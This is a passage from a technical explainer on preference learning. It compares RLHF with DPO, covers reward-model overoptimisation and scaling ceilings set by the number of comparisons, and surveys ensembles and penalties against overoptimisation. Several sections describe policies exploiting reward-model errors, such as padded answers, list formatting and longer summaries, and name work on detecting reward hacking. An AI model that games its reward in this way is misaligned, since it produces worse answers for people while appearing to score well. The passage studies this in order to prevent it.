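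In the earlier four-answer example, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and β at 1, the ideal policy wrote the answers 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of the time. Dividing each share by the original 25% and taking the logarithm gives about 0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. These values are 1 point apart, like the original scores, so they predict the same human choices.

### A controlled comparison on summaries

Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries to find where the theory fails. They used about 92,900 comparisons and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained on the same comparisons.

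They also trained both policies with DPO, so only the training pairs differed. One policy trained directly on the human comparisons. For the other, the fine-tuned model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt and the reward model ranked them. They kept only the top and bottom summaries as a new training pair. This is much simpler than PPO, since all the samples in a round come from the starting policy rather than from one that keeps changing.

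Both policies took the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o as judge, the policy trained on scored summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant across different numbers of human comparisons. A round of training on scored samples also improved a policy that had already been through DPO, and improved it more than a second pass through the human comparisons did.

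The judge's preferences cannot fully explain these results. Swamy and colleagues also measured the objective that both approaches are meant to optimise, which combines fit to the human comparisons with closeness to the reference policy. The extra round of scored samples improved that objective too, so DPO had not found the policy that optimises it best.

Redundant examples may help by making the search easier. Filling in some squares of a Sudoku puzzle makes it easier to finish, even though this adds no information because the original clues already determine the solution. Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation by adding prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the number of training pairs scored by the reward model, but the win rate hardly changed.

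That result counts against the idea that more scored samples always add more signal. It fits the plateaus Hou and colleagues found when they added prompts and samples. But it does not show that redundant examples are useless, because the first batch may already have provided all the help they could give.

The source of the samples also matters. In another variation, the researchers replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many models, with GPT-4o's judgements of summaries from the fine-tuned model alone. Scoring more of that model's summaries then gave about the same result as DPO, because the reward model was only relabelling the kind of summaries GPT-4o had already judged. Scoring samples from the DPO policy still improved the result.

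### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the **generation–verification gap**, the idea that for many tasks checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to learn that a route reaching the goal without crossing a wall is better than any other route, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point.

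Language models face a similar problem because they write one token at a time. A reward model scores the finished answer, but a policy has to favour good openings before it has written the rest. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, spell out what this requires. The ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each opening by exp(value/β), apart from rescaling, where

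value of an opening = β log (average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's ways of finishing it)

Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy completes one opening with answers that score 2 half the time and 0 the other half. That opening's value is log((e² + 1)/2), or about 1.43. If every completion of another opening scores 1, its value is 1. Both openings have an average score of 1, but the ideal policy favours the first by a factor of about 1.5. The reward model doesn't need these values, whereas DPO has to learn them from the comparisons, along with the preference itself.

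Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis has two steps:

1. The comparisons are enough to find a fairly simple reward model that judges well, even if they are too few to determine a good policy directly.
2. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are ideal for some simple reward model, instead of among all the policies the network could represent.

The explanation must hold even when the reward model and the policy are the same size and so can represent equally many functions. Swamy and colleagues rely on the observation that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from relatively few examples. They also prove that direct fitting would match RLHF if it searched only the smaller set of policies, but they know of no practical way to restrict the search except by training a reward model first.

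Some of their measurements support the idea that summaries are fairly easy to judge. In best-of-N selection, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was not clearly better. An ordinary reward model also predicted held-out comparisons better than a DPO policy did when used as a reward model.

### Two tasks where the advantage disappeared

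If training on scored samples helps because judging is easier to learn than writing, the advantage should disappear when the two are about equally hard to learn. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by shortening the task to two-word summaries, which leave a policy little to plan and should make writing about as easy to learn as judging. GPT-4o supplied the pairs and the preferences. Training on scored samples improved the DPO policy's win rate by about 1 point at most.

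Their second test made judging harder by replacing the preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words in a summary match a human-written reference summary in the same order. To predict this score exactly, a reward model would have to store the reference summary for every post, and a model that had stored them could write them out. Scored samples brought no gain, but an extra pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

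Both results match the prediction, but both have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that has not seen the reference summary for a new post can only estimate its wording, and inaccurate scores would make training worse whatever the reason for RLHF's usual advantage.

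The hypothesis also predicts that the advantage should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would determine the policy directly. The gap instead holds steady at 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues conclude that summarisation would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains. That is plausible, but the prediction remains untested. They claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others they considered.

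### Why a DPO policy is a worse judge

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that a DPO policy usually judges answers less accurately than an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. But they dispute this account's claim that the policy is less accurate because it must also learn to write good answers.

The proof relies on DPO scoring an answer by how much training changes its probability. Suppose a model writes a correct solution once in a trillion attempts. If training raises that to once in 100 billion and leaves the wrong answers almost unchanged, every correct solution will outscore every wrong one. The model can then judge solutions perfectly, although it still has almost no chance of writing a correct one.

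Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained as a DPO-style judge identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs but generated no valid routes itself. An ordinary reward model identified the valid route in 98.0% of pairs.

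They blame wording instead. An ordinary reward model scores the hidden state at the end of an answer, which largely reflects meaning, so what it learns from one sentence carries over to paraphrases. A DPO policy's scores depend on the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of one sentence can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. In a small experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement. Both were always right on the original wording. On paraphrased answers, the ordinary reward model was still always right, but the DPO model was right only 2% of the time.

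Tests with six larger language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) gave less extreme results. The table shows average accuracy after training on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset.

| Test answers | Ordinary reward model | DPO-style judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The first two rows suggest that a reward model can make better use of the pretrained network's existing representation of meaning than DPO does from the same starting point. This advantage is not general, since the DPO-style judge did better on unfamiliar subjects in the last row.

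Razin and colleagues accept that the generation–verification gap may help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. Their results show only that the gap does not explain the difference in judging accuracy, which removes one reason to believe Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis.

### Answers the comparisons don't cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain RLHF's advantage by coverage, meaning how well the answers in the dataset represent those a policy might write. (The "online" in the title refers to sampling from the current policy, not to new human labels.)

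DPO's loss depends only on answers in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, every comparison is between A and B, and the best fit makes A twice as likely as B. Then a policy that writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and some other answer, C, 10% and a policy that writes A 6% of the time, B 3% and C 91% both have the lowest possible loss.

RLHF measures its KL penalty on the answers that the policy writes. The second policy would mostly write C, so its penalty would be large if the reference policy rarely wrote C. Song and colleagues prove that if every score lies between −R and R, the KL divergence of the policy that RLHF finds from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. RLHF therefore only needs the reference policy to cover answers from policies within that distance, while DPO needs it to cover every possible answer.

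The theory suggests that unscored samples alone should help. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which uses no reward model. It trains on the human comparisons with DPO and adds a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples. On the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as judge, HyPO raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 46.4% and that of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5%. The larger model's KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49 nats.

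Part of the benefit of sampling therefore comes from keeping the policy near its starting point. But HyPO's win rates were lower than those published for PPO on the same task. Swamy and colleagues point out that a large gap remained between their two approaches even though both used the same form of regularisation.

### Samples from the current policy

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested coverage more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained policies with 770 million parameters using IPO, a relative of DPO, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgement. Across four datasets, policies trained on their own scored samples generally did better than policies trained on fixed comparisons at the same KL divergence.

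The researchers then saved every pair of answers from the successful runs, along with the labels from the smaller preference model used in training. Training a new policy on these pairs in their original order reproduced the run almost exactly. When the researchers shuffled the same labeled pairs, the new policy did little better on three of the four datasets than one trained on the original fixed comparisons. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, the policy trained on shuffled pairs did nearly as well as the original run.

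A dataset of better answers, all written by the strong, fully trained policies, improved the starting model only slightly. Data similar to what the policy would currently write helped more. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the match didn't have to be exact.

Swamy and colleagues object that this leaves the mechanism unclear. The labels on the policy's samples come from a model trained on the same fixed comparisons, and in principle a program could calculate the ideal policy from the reward model without sampling, though this is impossible in practice. The two explanations are compatible. Learning a reward model first may give training a better target, while samples from the current policy give it a workable way to reach that target. A good preference model is not enough by itself, since the shuffled runs used labels from the same model and still fell short.

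*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which sampling from the policy helped most when the reference policy rarely produced the highest-scoring answers. If it already produced them often, supervised training on good answers from a fixed dataset could work well.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to how training moves probability between answers. Supervised training on good answers spreads probability across all of them. Reinforcement learning also pushes down answers with below-average scores, and it can quickly concentrate probability on a few good ones. This is often an advantage because a policy needs only one good answer to each prompt. DPO pushes down rejected answers too, which helps explain why it also did better than purely supervised methods. They also found that the benefits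 of fresh samples and of pushing down bad answers add to each other.

### When each method should win

Shi and colleagues study what happens when the reward model or the policy cannot express everything it needs to. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so any remaining difference comes from the limits of these networks.

| | The reward model can express people's true preferences | The reward model cannot |
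|---|---|---|
| **The policy can express the ideal policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| **The policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

They place Swamy and colleagues' explanation in the bottom-left case. A policy has to represent the value of every opening, so its network is likely to be inadequate before a reward model's is. That would also explain why a 6-billion-parameter reward model could train InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy. In the top-right case, passing the comparisons through an inadequate reward model loses information that DPO would keep.

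When comparisons are limited, RLHF can have an advantage over DPO even if both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues built a task with two-token answers in which only k of d features affect people's preference for the first token. A reward model can use this to learn from far fewer comparisons, as in Yao and colleagues' work on sparse preferences. DPO can't do this because the value of a first token also depends on what the reference policy tends to write next, which involves many more features.

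The theorem has limited practical use. Shi and colleagues prove the lower limit on DPO's error only when the number of comparisons is at least roughly the square of the number of features. With 2,048 features, that is about 4 million comparisons, more than Meta collected for Llama 2. The best guarantee for RLHF also assumes a method that is impractical to compute, and the guarantee for a practical method is weaker than DPO's with that many comparisons.

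Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with the theory. RLHF did better than DPO when the researchers froze half the policy's layers, but worse when they weakened the reward model. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned preferences more accurately than DPO as the data became scarcer. But the tests with weakened networks used a version of DPO that receives true preferences on newly sampled answers, so some of its advantage over a weak reward model may come from the extra labels.

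### Larger models and stronger judges

The advantage of fresh samples may depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, for training models to judge code. GRPO's lead in best-of-N selection fell from 23.3 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.7 points with 14 billion. In the larger models, fresh samples made no noticeable difference to how well training on easy problems carried over to hard ones. Tang and colleagues had found that the gap persisted with larger policies, but their models were much smaller and older.

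*Aletheia* trained its models on code problems with checkable results, so a new sample could add information about which judgements were correct. The paper is therefore an imperfect test of whether scored samples help without new information.

Whether a stronger judge helps seems to depend on the task. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with language models as judges. A trained 32-billion-parameter judge improved the policy, but training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave no improvement over using the same model without judge training. The paper concludes that a judge must be more capable than the policy. For summaries, however, Swamy and colleagues found that larger reward models made no clear difference.

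The mathematics result is weaker evidence for the generation–verification gap than it first appears, because the 32-billion-parameter model that scores the samples learned more in pretraining than the 1.7-billion-parameter policy. Its scores can therefore give the policy new information. Any developer who uses a reward model larger than the policy adds information in this way, without collecting new comparisons.

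Training on fresh samples still depends on what the policy can write. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes preference training on fresh samples as mainly reshaping a model's existing behaviour rather than greatly widening its range. More training also does not help indefinitely. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, win rates rose and then fell as policies, including those trained on their own samples, moved away from the starting model.

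## How far a fixed set of comparisons can be pushed

The falling win rates in Tang and colleagues' experiments are an example of overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target. In practice, a developer with a fixed set of comparisons needs to know at what point the answers start to get worse and how far additional comparisons would move that point.

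### Measuring the decline

Finding the turning point with human judges would take a great many labels, because people would have to judge the policy's answers again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model gave each answer a "gold" reward, which stood in for true human preference, and the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair counted as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward throughout.

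The proxy's scores kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-N reaches its largest gain at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates per prompt. At 16 nats the gain is back to zero. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls more slowly, reaching zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000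 candidates, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies gave a higher peak and a gentler decline. More comparisons helped too, but a and b followed no clean pattern as the dataset grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. Three more passes through the same data lowered the loss to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

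A 6-billion-parameter policy did not overoptimise sooner than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. Its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, though it gained less because it started from better answers. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

The gold reward is also a model with faults. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 it was a description of a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000 it was an account of how potholes damage passing vehicles (0.55). The pothole answer therefore scores higher than the sponge on the experiment's own measure of quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design misses any gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that errors in the gold and proxy models may be correlated, which would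 hide some of the overoptimisation.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random noise in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

points of gold reward. If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. Progress is slower than the scores suggest, but it never reverses.

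A reversal happens only if the reward model makes large errors on kinds of answers that were rare in the comparisons. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the data, the model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind cause most of the decline.

A made-up example shows how the rise and fall happen. Suppose the reference policy writes a good answer 50% of the time and a weak one 49.9% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores them 1 and 0. The other 0.1% of the time, the policy writes a padded answer that deserves −2, but the reward model gives it 3. The table gives the ideal policy for this reward model as the KL penalty weight β falls.

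| β | Padded answers | Average score | Average gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 2.71 | −1.57 | 5.57 |

The reward model would do well on an ordinary test set because it is wrong about only one answer in a thousand, but training still leads the language model to that answer.

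*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule. Under the ideal policy for a faulty reward model, each answer's probability is its probability under the ideal policy for the gold reward, multiplied by exp(error/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The padded answer's error is 5 points, so the factor is about 148 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.5 and 485 million at β = 0.25.

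Best-of-N has a similar weakness. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far its answers fall short of those of a good comparison policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

shortfall ≤ C/N + ε × √N

C is larger when the reference policy rarely writes the comparison policy's answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's own answers. Drawing more candidates shrinks the first term because a good answer is more likely to appear, but it also produces more of the rare answers that the reward model may badly overrate. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 1.03 at N = 10, 0.2 at N = 100 and 1.0 at N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall does grow in proportion to √N, so the second term is not just an artefact of a cautious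 proof.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT proposed a formula for how the best attainable reward depends on the number of comparisons (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*). None of the results above gives such a formula.

They reduce the problem to picking the best item from a pool. The pool contains a large number of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being relevant to any given prompt. A developer collects comparisons on M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. A prompt then arrives, and the policy picks one of the relevant answers. The reference policy picks without information about rewards, so it earns μ on average, and the gain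 is whatever the new policy earns above that. If K is the most the policy may move from the reference policy, in nats, then

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, and each has its own short proof.

The proof for K rests on a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of exp(f) under the reference policy. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The reference policy's choices ignore the rewards, so the log term is at most t²σ²/2, as for a normal distribution. Dividing by t gives

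gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The proof for M starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contains no information about any other answer, so picking one of those earns μ on average. Now suppose, generously, that the labels revealed the exact reward of every compared answer. The policy could still do no better than take the best relevant one, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant. Let Z be that answer's reward minus μ, or zero if no relevant answer beats μ. Adding up the contributions of the separate answers shows that

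average of exp(tZ) ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

The average of Z is at most 1/t times the log of the left-hand side, so the gain is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The ceiling rises slowly with the number of comparisons, for the same reason that the tallest of a million people is not much taller than the tallest of 10,000. With p = 1, the gain is at most 4.45σ for 10,000 comparisons and 5.39σ for a million, so collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by 21%.

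| Comparisons | Ceiling, p = 1 | Ceiling, p = 0.01 | KL at which the labels become the limit, p = 1 | The same, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 3.26σ | 9.9 nats | 5.3 nats |
| 1 million | 5.39σ | 4.45σ | 14.5 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100 million | 6.18σ | 5.39σ | 19.1 nats | 14.5 nats |

The parameter p roughly measures how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another. At p = 1, every compared answer is a candidate for every prompt. At p = 0.01, only one in a hundred is, so a million comparisons are worth 10,000 fully relevant ones. Nobody can measure p directly, and Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized quantity.

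The ceiling applies however a developer uses the labels, with or without a reward model, and whether or not the labels contain mistakes. But it depends on rewards being independent, meaning that judging one answer reveals nothing about any other. Real reward models score new answers using features from pretraining, so they also draw on information from outside the comparisons. The formula is therefore a better guide to how gains grow than to the most a language model can achieve.

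For large datasets, a simple construction guarantees a gain within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling, so the slow growth is not just the result of a loose proof. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers. If the labels are error-free, this ranks the answers completely, and the policy can choose the best one. Ten thousand comparisons rank 141 answers, the best of which averages about 2.6σ above the mean. A million rank 1,414, and the best averages about 3.3σ above the mean. (Choosing each pair based on earlier results could do better, since a knockout tournament finds the best of 10,001 answers in 10,000 comparisons.) If the labels are noisy, the policy can choose the answer that won the largest share of its comparisons, and the resulting loss shrinks to zero as the number of answers grows.

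### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a modern version of the gold-reward design. The gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed reference policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons on 2 prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000.

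The reference policy generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers selected among these answers by best-of-N, and separately reweighted them by exp(score/β), which approximates the ideal policy without training. For each method, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of optimisation, then fitted straight lines against √(log M) and three alternatives. The table shows the share of variation (R²) that each line explained for best-of-N with the smallest proxy.

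| Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| With noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

Without label noise, the √(log M) line had an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 across all three proxies and both methods. When noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, R² was about 0.95 to 0.96 for the two smaller proxies. The 4-billion-parameter proxy was not tested with noise.

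These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker at separating √(log M) from log M, which fits the smallest proxy about as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests on the noise-free data favour √(log M). The choice affects extrapolation, since going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 under √(log M), and 74% under log M.

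Each line also had a free slope and a free starting point, so the fits support the shape of the curve but provide little evidence about its height. If p = 1, the theory taken literally conflicts with the data. Best-of-8,192 moves a policy only 8 nats, so the KL budget should have become the limit at about 1,500 comparisons, yet the gold reward kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. Either p is below about 0.005, or the formula only roughly predicts where one limit takes over from the other.

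The assumption that rewards are normally distributed seems to matter less. Gold rewards for four sample prompts were all skewed towards low values, but the fit was still good. The line also fits smoothly from 600 comparisons up, so the threshold near 2,000 in the 2022 experiments may be specific to those older models.

These tests used no human labels and no reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues fixed all the pairs in advance and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts. Adding more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve. They also used the gold reward to find the best optimisation strength for each proxy, which a developer with only the comparisons could not do.

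### Choosing how far to optimise

The theory suggests that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the labels' value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation with no possible gain. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only another 0.69 nats. In best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is close to log N − 1, so the number of candidates can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

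Trained policies often go much further than this. The DPO policy in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiment was 69 nats from its starting point, while Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would justify at most 14.9 nats even with p = 1. But a nat of divergence has less effect in training than in best-of-N. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise, although its gold reward eventually reached a higher peak. Training can change a policy in many ways unrelated to the reward, and these changes add to the divergence.

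Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this inefficiency by calculating the highest average score that any method could reach at each KL divergence, using 10,000 answers per prompt from the reference policy. On summarisation and on a safety task, best-of-N came close to that limit throughout, but at the largest divergences it needed almost 10,000 candidates per prompt, which is too much computation for everyday use. PPO, DPO and GRPO scored well below the limit even after an extensive search for good settings, so a KL budget taken from the theory is only a rough starting point for a real training run.

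A KL penalty doesn't remove the need to choose a stopping point. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a penalised policy had the same gold reward as an unpenalised one at the same KL divergence. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The best stopping point is hard to detect from a training run's own metrics. *EvalStop* (2026) compares several rules for automatically stopping overoptimised runs. Stopping when the training loss levels off caught only 38.3% of these runs and ended 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at about the same time in both. Ending every run at a fixed point saved the most compute but cut short 64.5% of healthy runs. A rule based on outside evaluations of the policy's answers ended only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it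 stopped were overoptimised.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead stops training when a detector finds signs of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and GPT-4 as judge, this gave higher win rates than a standard reward model with a KL penalty. Limiting N is the best-of-N equivalent of stopping early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing too strongly against an imperfect reward model must lower the true reward, and introduces HedgeTune, a method for finding the best setting. Stopping at the right point preserves the gains already made but doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

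### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons make partly different mistakes, so when one scores an answer too high, the others may not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models from one pretrained network, changing only the random seed. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and in some runs they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human error.

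In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than single reward models did on average when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when labels were noisy. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble or penalising disagreement between its models stopped the decline in gold reward. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, because one very high score can pull up the average.

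Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final reward. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit. These models can also share a network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three scoring layers reached about the same gold reward as three full reward models.

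Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human comparisons. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each copy. On ordinary test pairs, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. Their scores differed much more on answers from a policy optimised against one of them, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

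This made it useful to pretrain reward models separately. When a single large reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the win rate over the supervised model was 85.3%. An ensemble of five reward models from one pretraining run raised it to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five different runs raised it to 90%. A still larger reward model determined the winners, but it was trained on the same comparisons and may have shared some of the other models' errors.

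Even the separately pretrained ensembles had faults in common. When the goal was helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, while in the human data it was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

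Comparing the reward models did not expose these faults because the models agreed. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this result. As more reward models are averaged, the outcome approaches that of training on the average score they converge to, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models. That limiting average is the gold reward if the models' errors are independent and cancel out, but adding models cannot remove an error they all share. In the made-up case of the padded answers, an ensemble helps if one reward model in five gives them a 3, but not if all five do.

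### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic methods, like the one Zhu and colleagues analysed, lower the scores of answers that the reward model may be judging badly. Huang and colleagues get a similar effect in best-of-N by changing how strongly a high score counts. Instead of multiplying an answer's probability by exp(score/β), their method multiplies it by

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where λ is whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor grows in proportion to the score rather than exponentially, so a rare answer with a huge score gains much less. In the padded-answer case with β = 0.25, the exponential rule produces padded answers 85% of the time and this rule 1% of the time.

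For any fixed β, the method's guarantee does not weaken as N grows. Ordinary best-of-N lacks this protection because N determines both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the scores. On GSM8K, accuracy eventually fell as N increased under best-of-N but stayed roughly level under the pessimistic method. However, β is hard to choose. With β = 0.001, the same rule would produce only padded answers, and the best value depends on the reward model's true error and on how well the reference policy covers good answers, neither of which a developer knows.

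Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate the risk for each answer separately. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the policy's typical answers, which requires prompts but no human labels. The network predicts these features poorly for unusual answers, so the method lowers the scores of those answers by subtracting a multiple of the prediction error. The table shows accuracy when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 512 candidates per question and the small network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions.

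| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. The reward model alone had peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates, while the reward model combined with the penalty peaked at 82.6% and lost only 1.5 points by 512 candidates. On the two harder tests, the reward model's scores had become misleading, so ignoring them and picking the most typical answer worked best.

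The penalty alone came within a point of the combined method even on GSM8K, so most of the improvement came from avoiding strange answers rather than from making better use of the reward model. In one example from the paper, the reward model gave the highest score among 1,000 candidates to a long solution that reached the wrong result and ignored the required format, which made it unusual and easy to catch. A wrong answer in the usual format would be harder to detect this way. The penalty also lowers the score of an answer that is unusual because it is better than anything the policy normally writes. Yu and colleagues tested only questions with a single correct answer, where being typical is less of a drawback than it would be in a poem.

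## How errors in the labels are amplified

In the gold-reward experiments, the labels were correct by definition, so the only errors were the reward model's. Human labelers also make errors, and if they mistakenly favor the same flaw, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will favor it too. Reinforcement learning will then make that flaw more common in the policy's answers, just as it does with good qualities.

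### Random errors and shared errors

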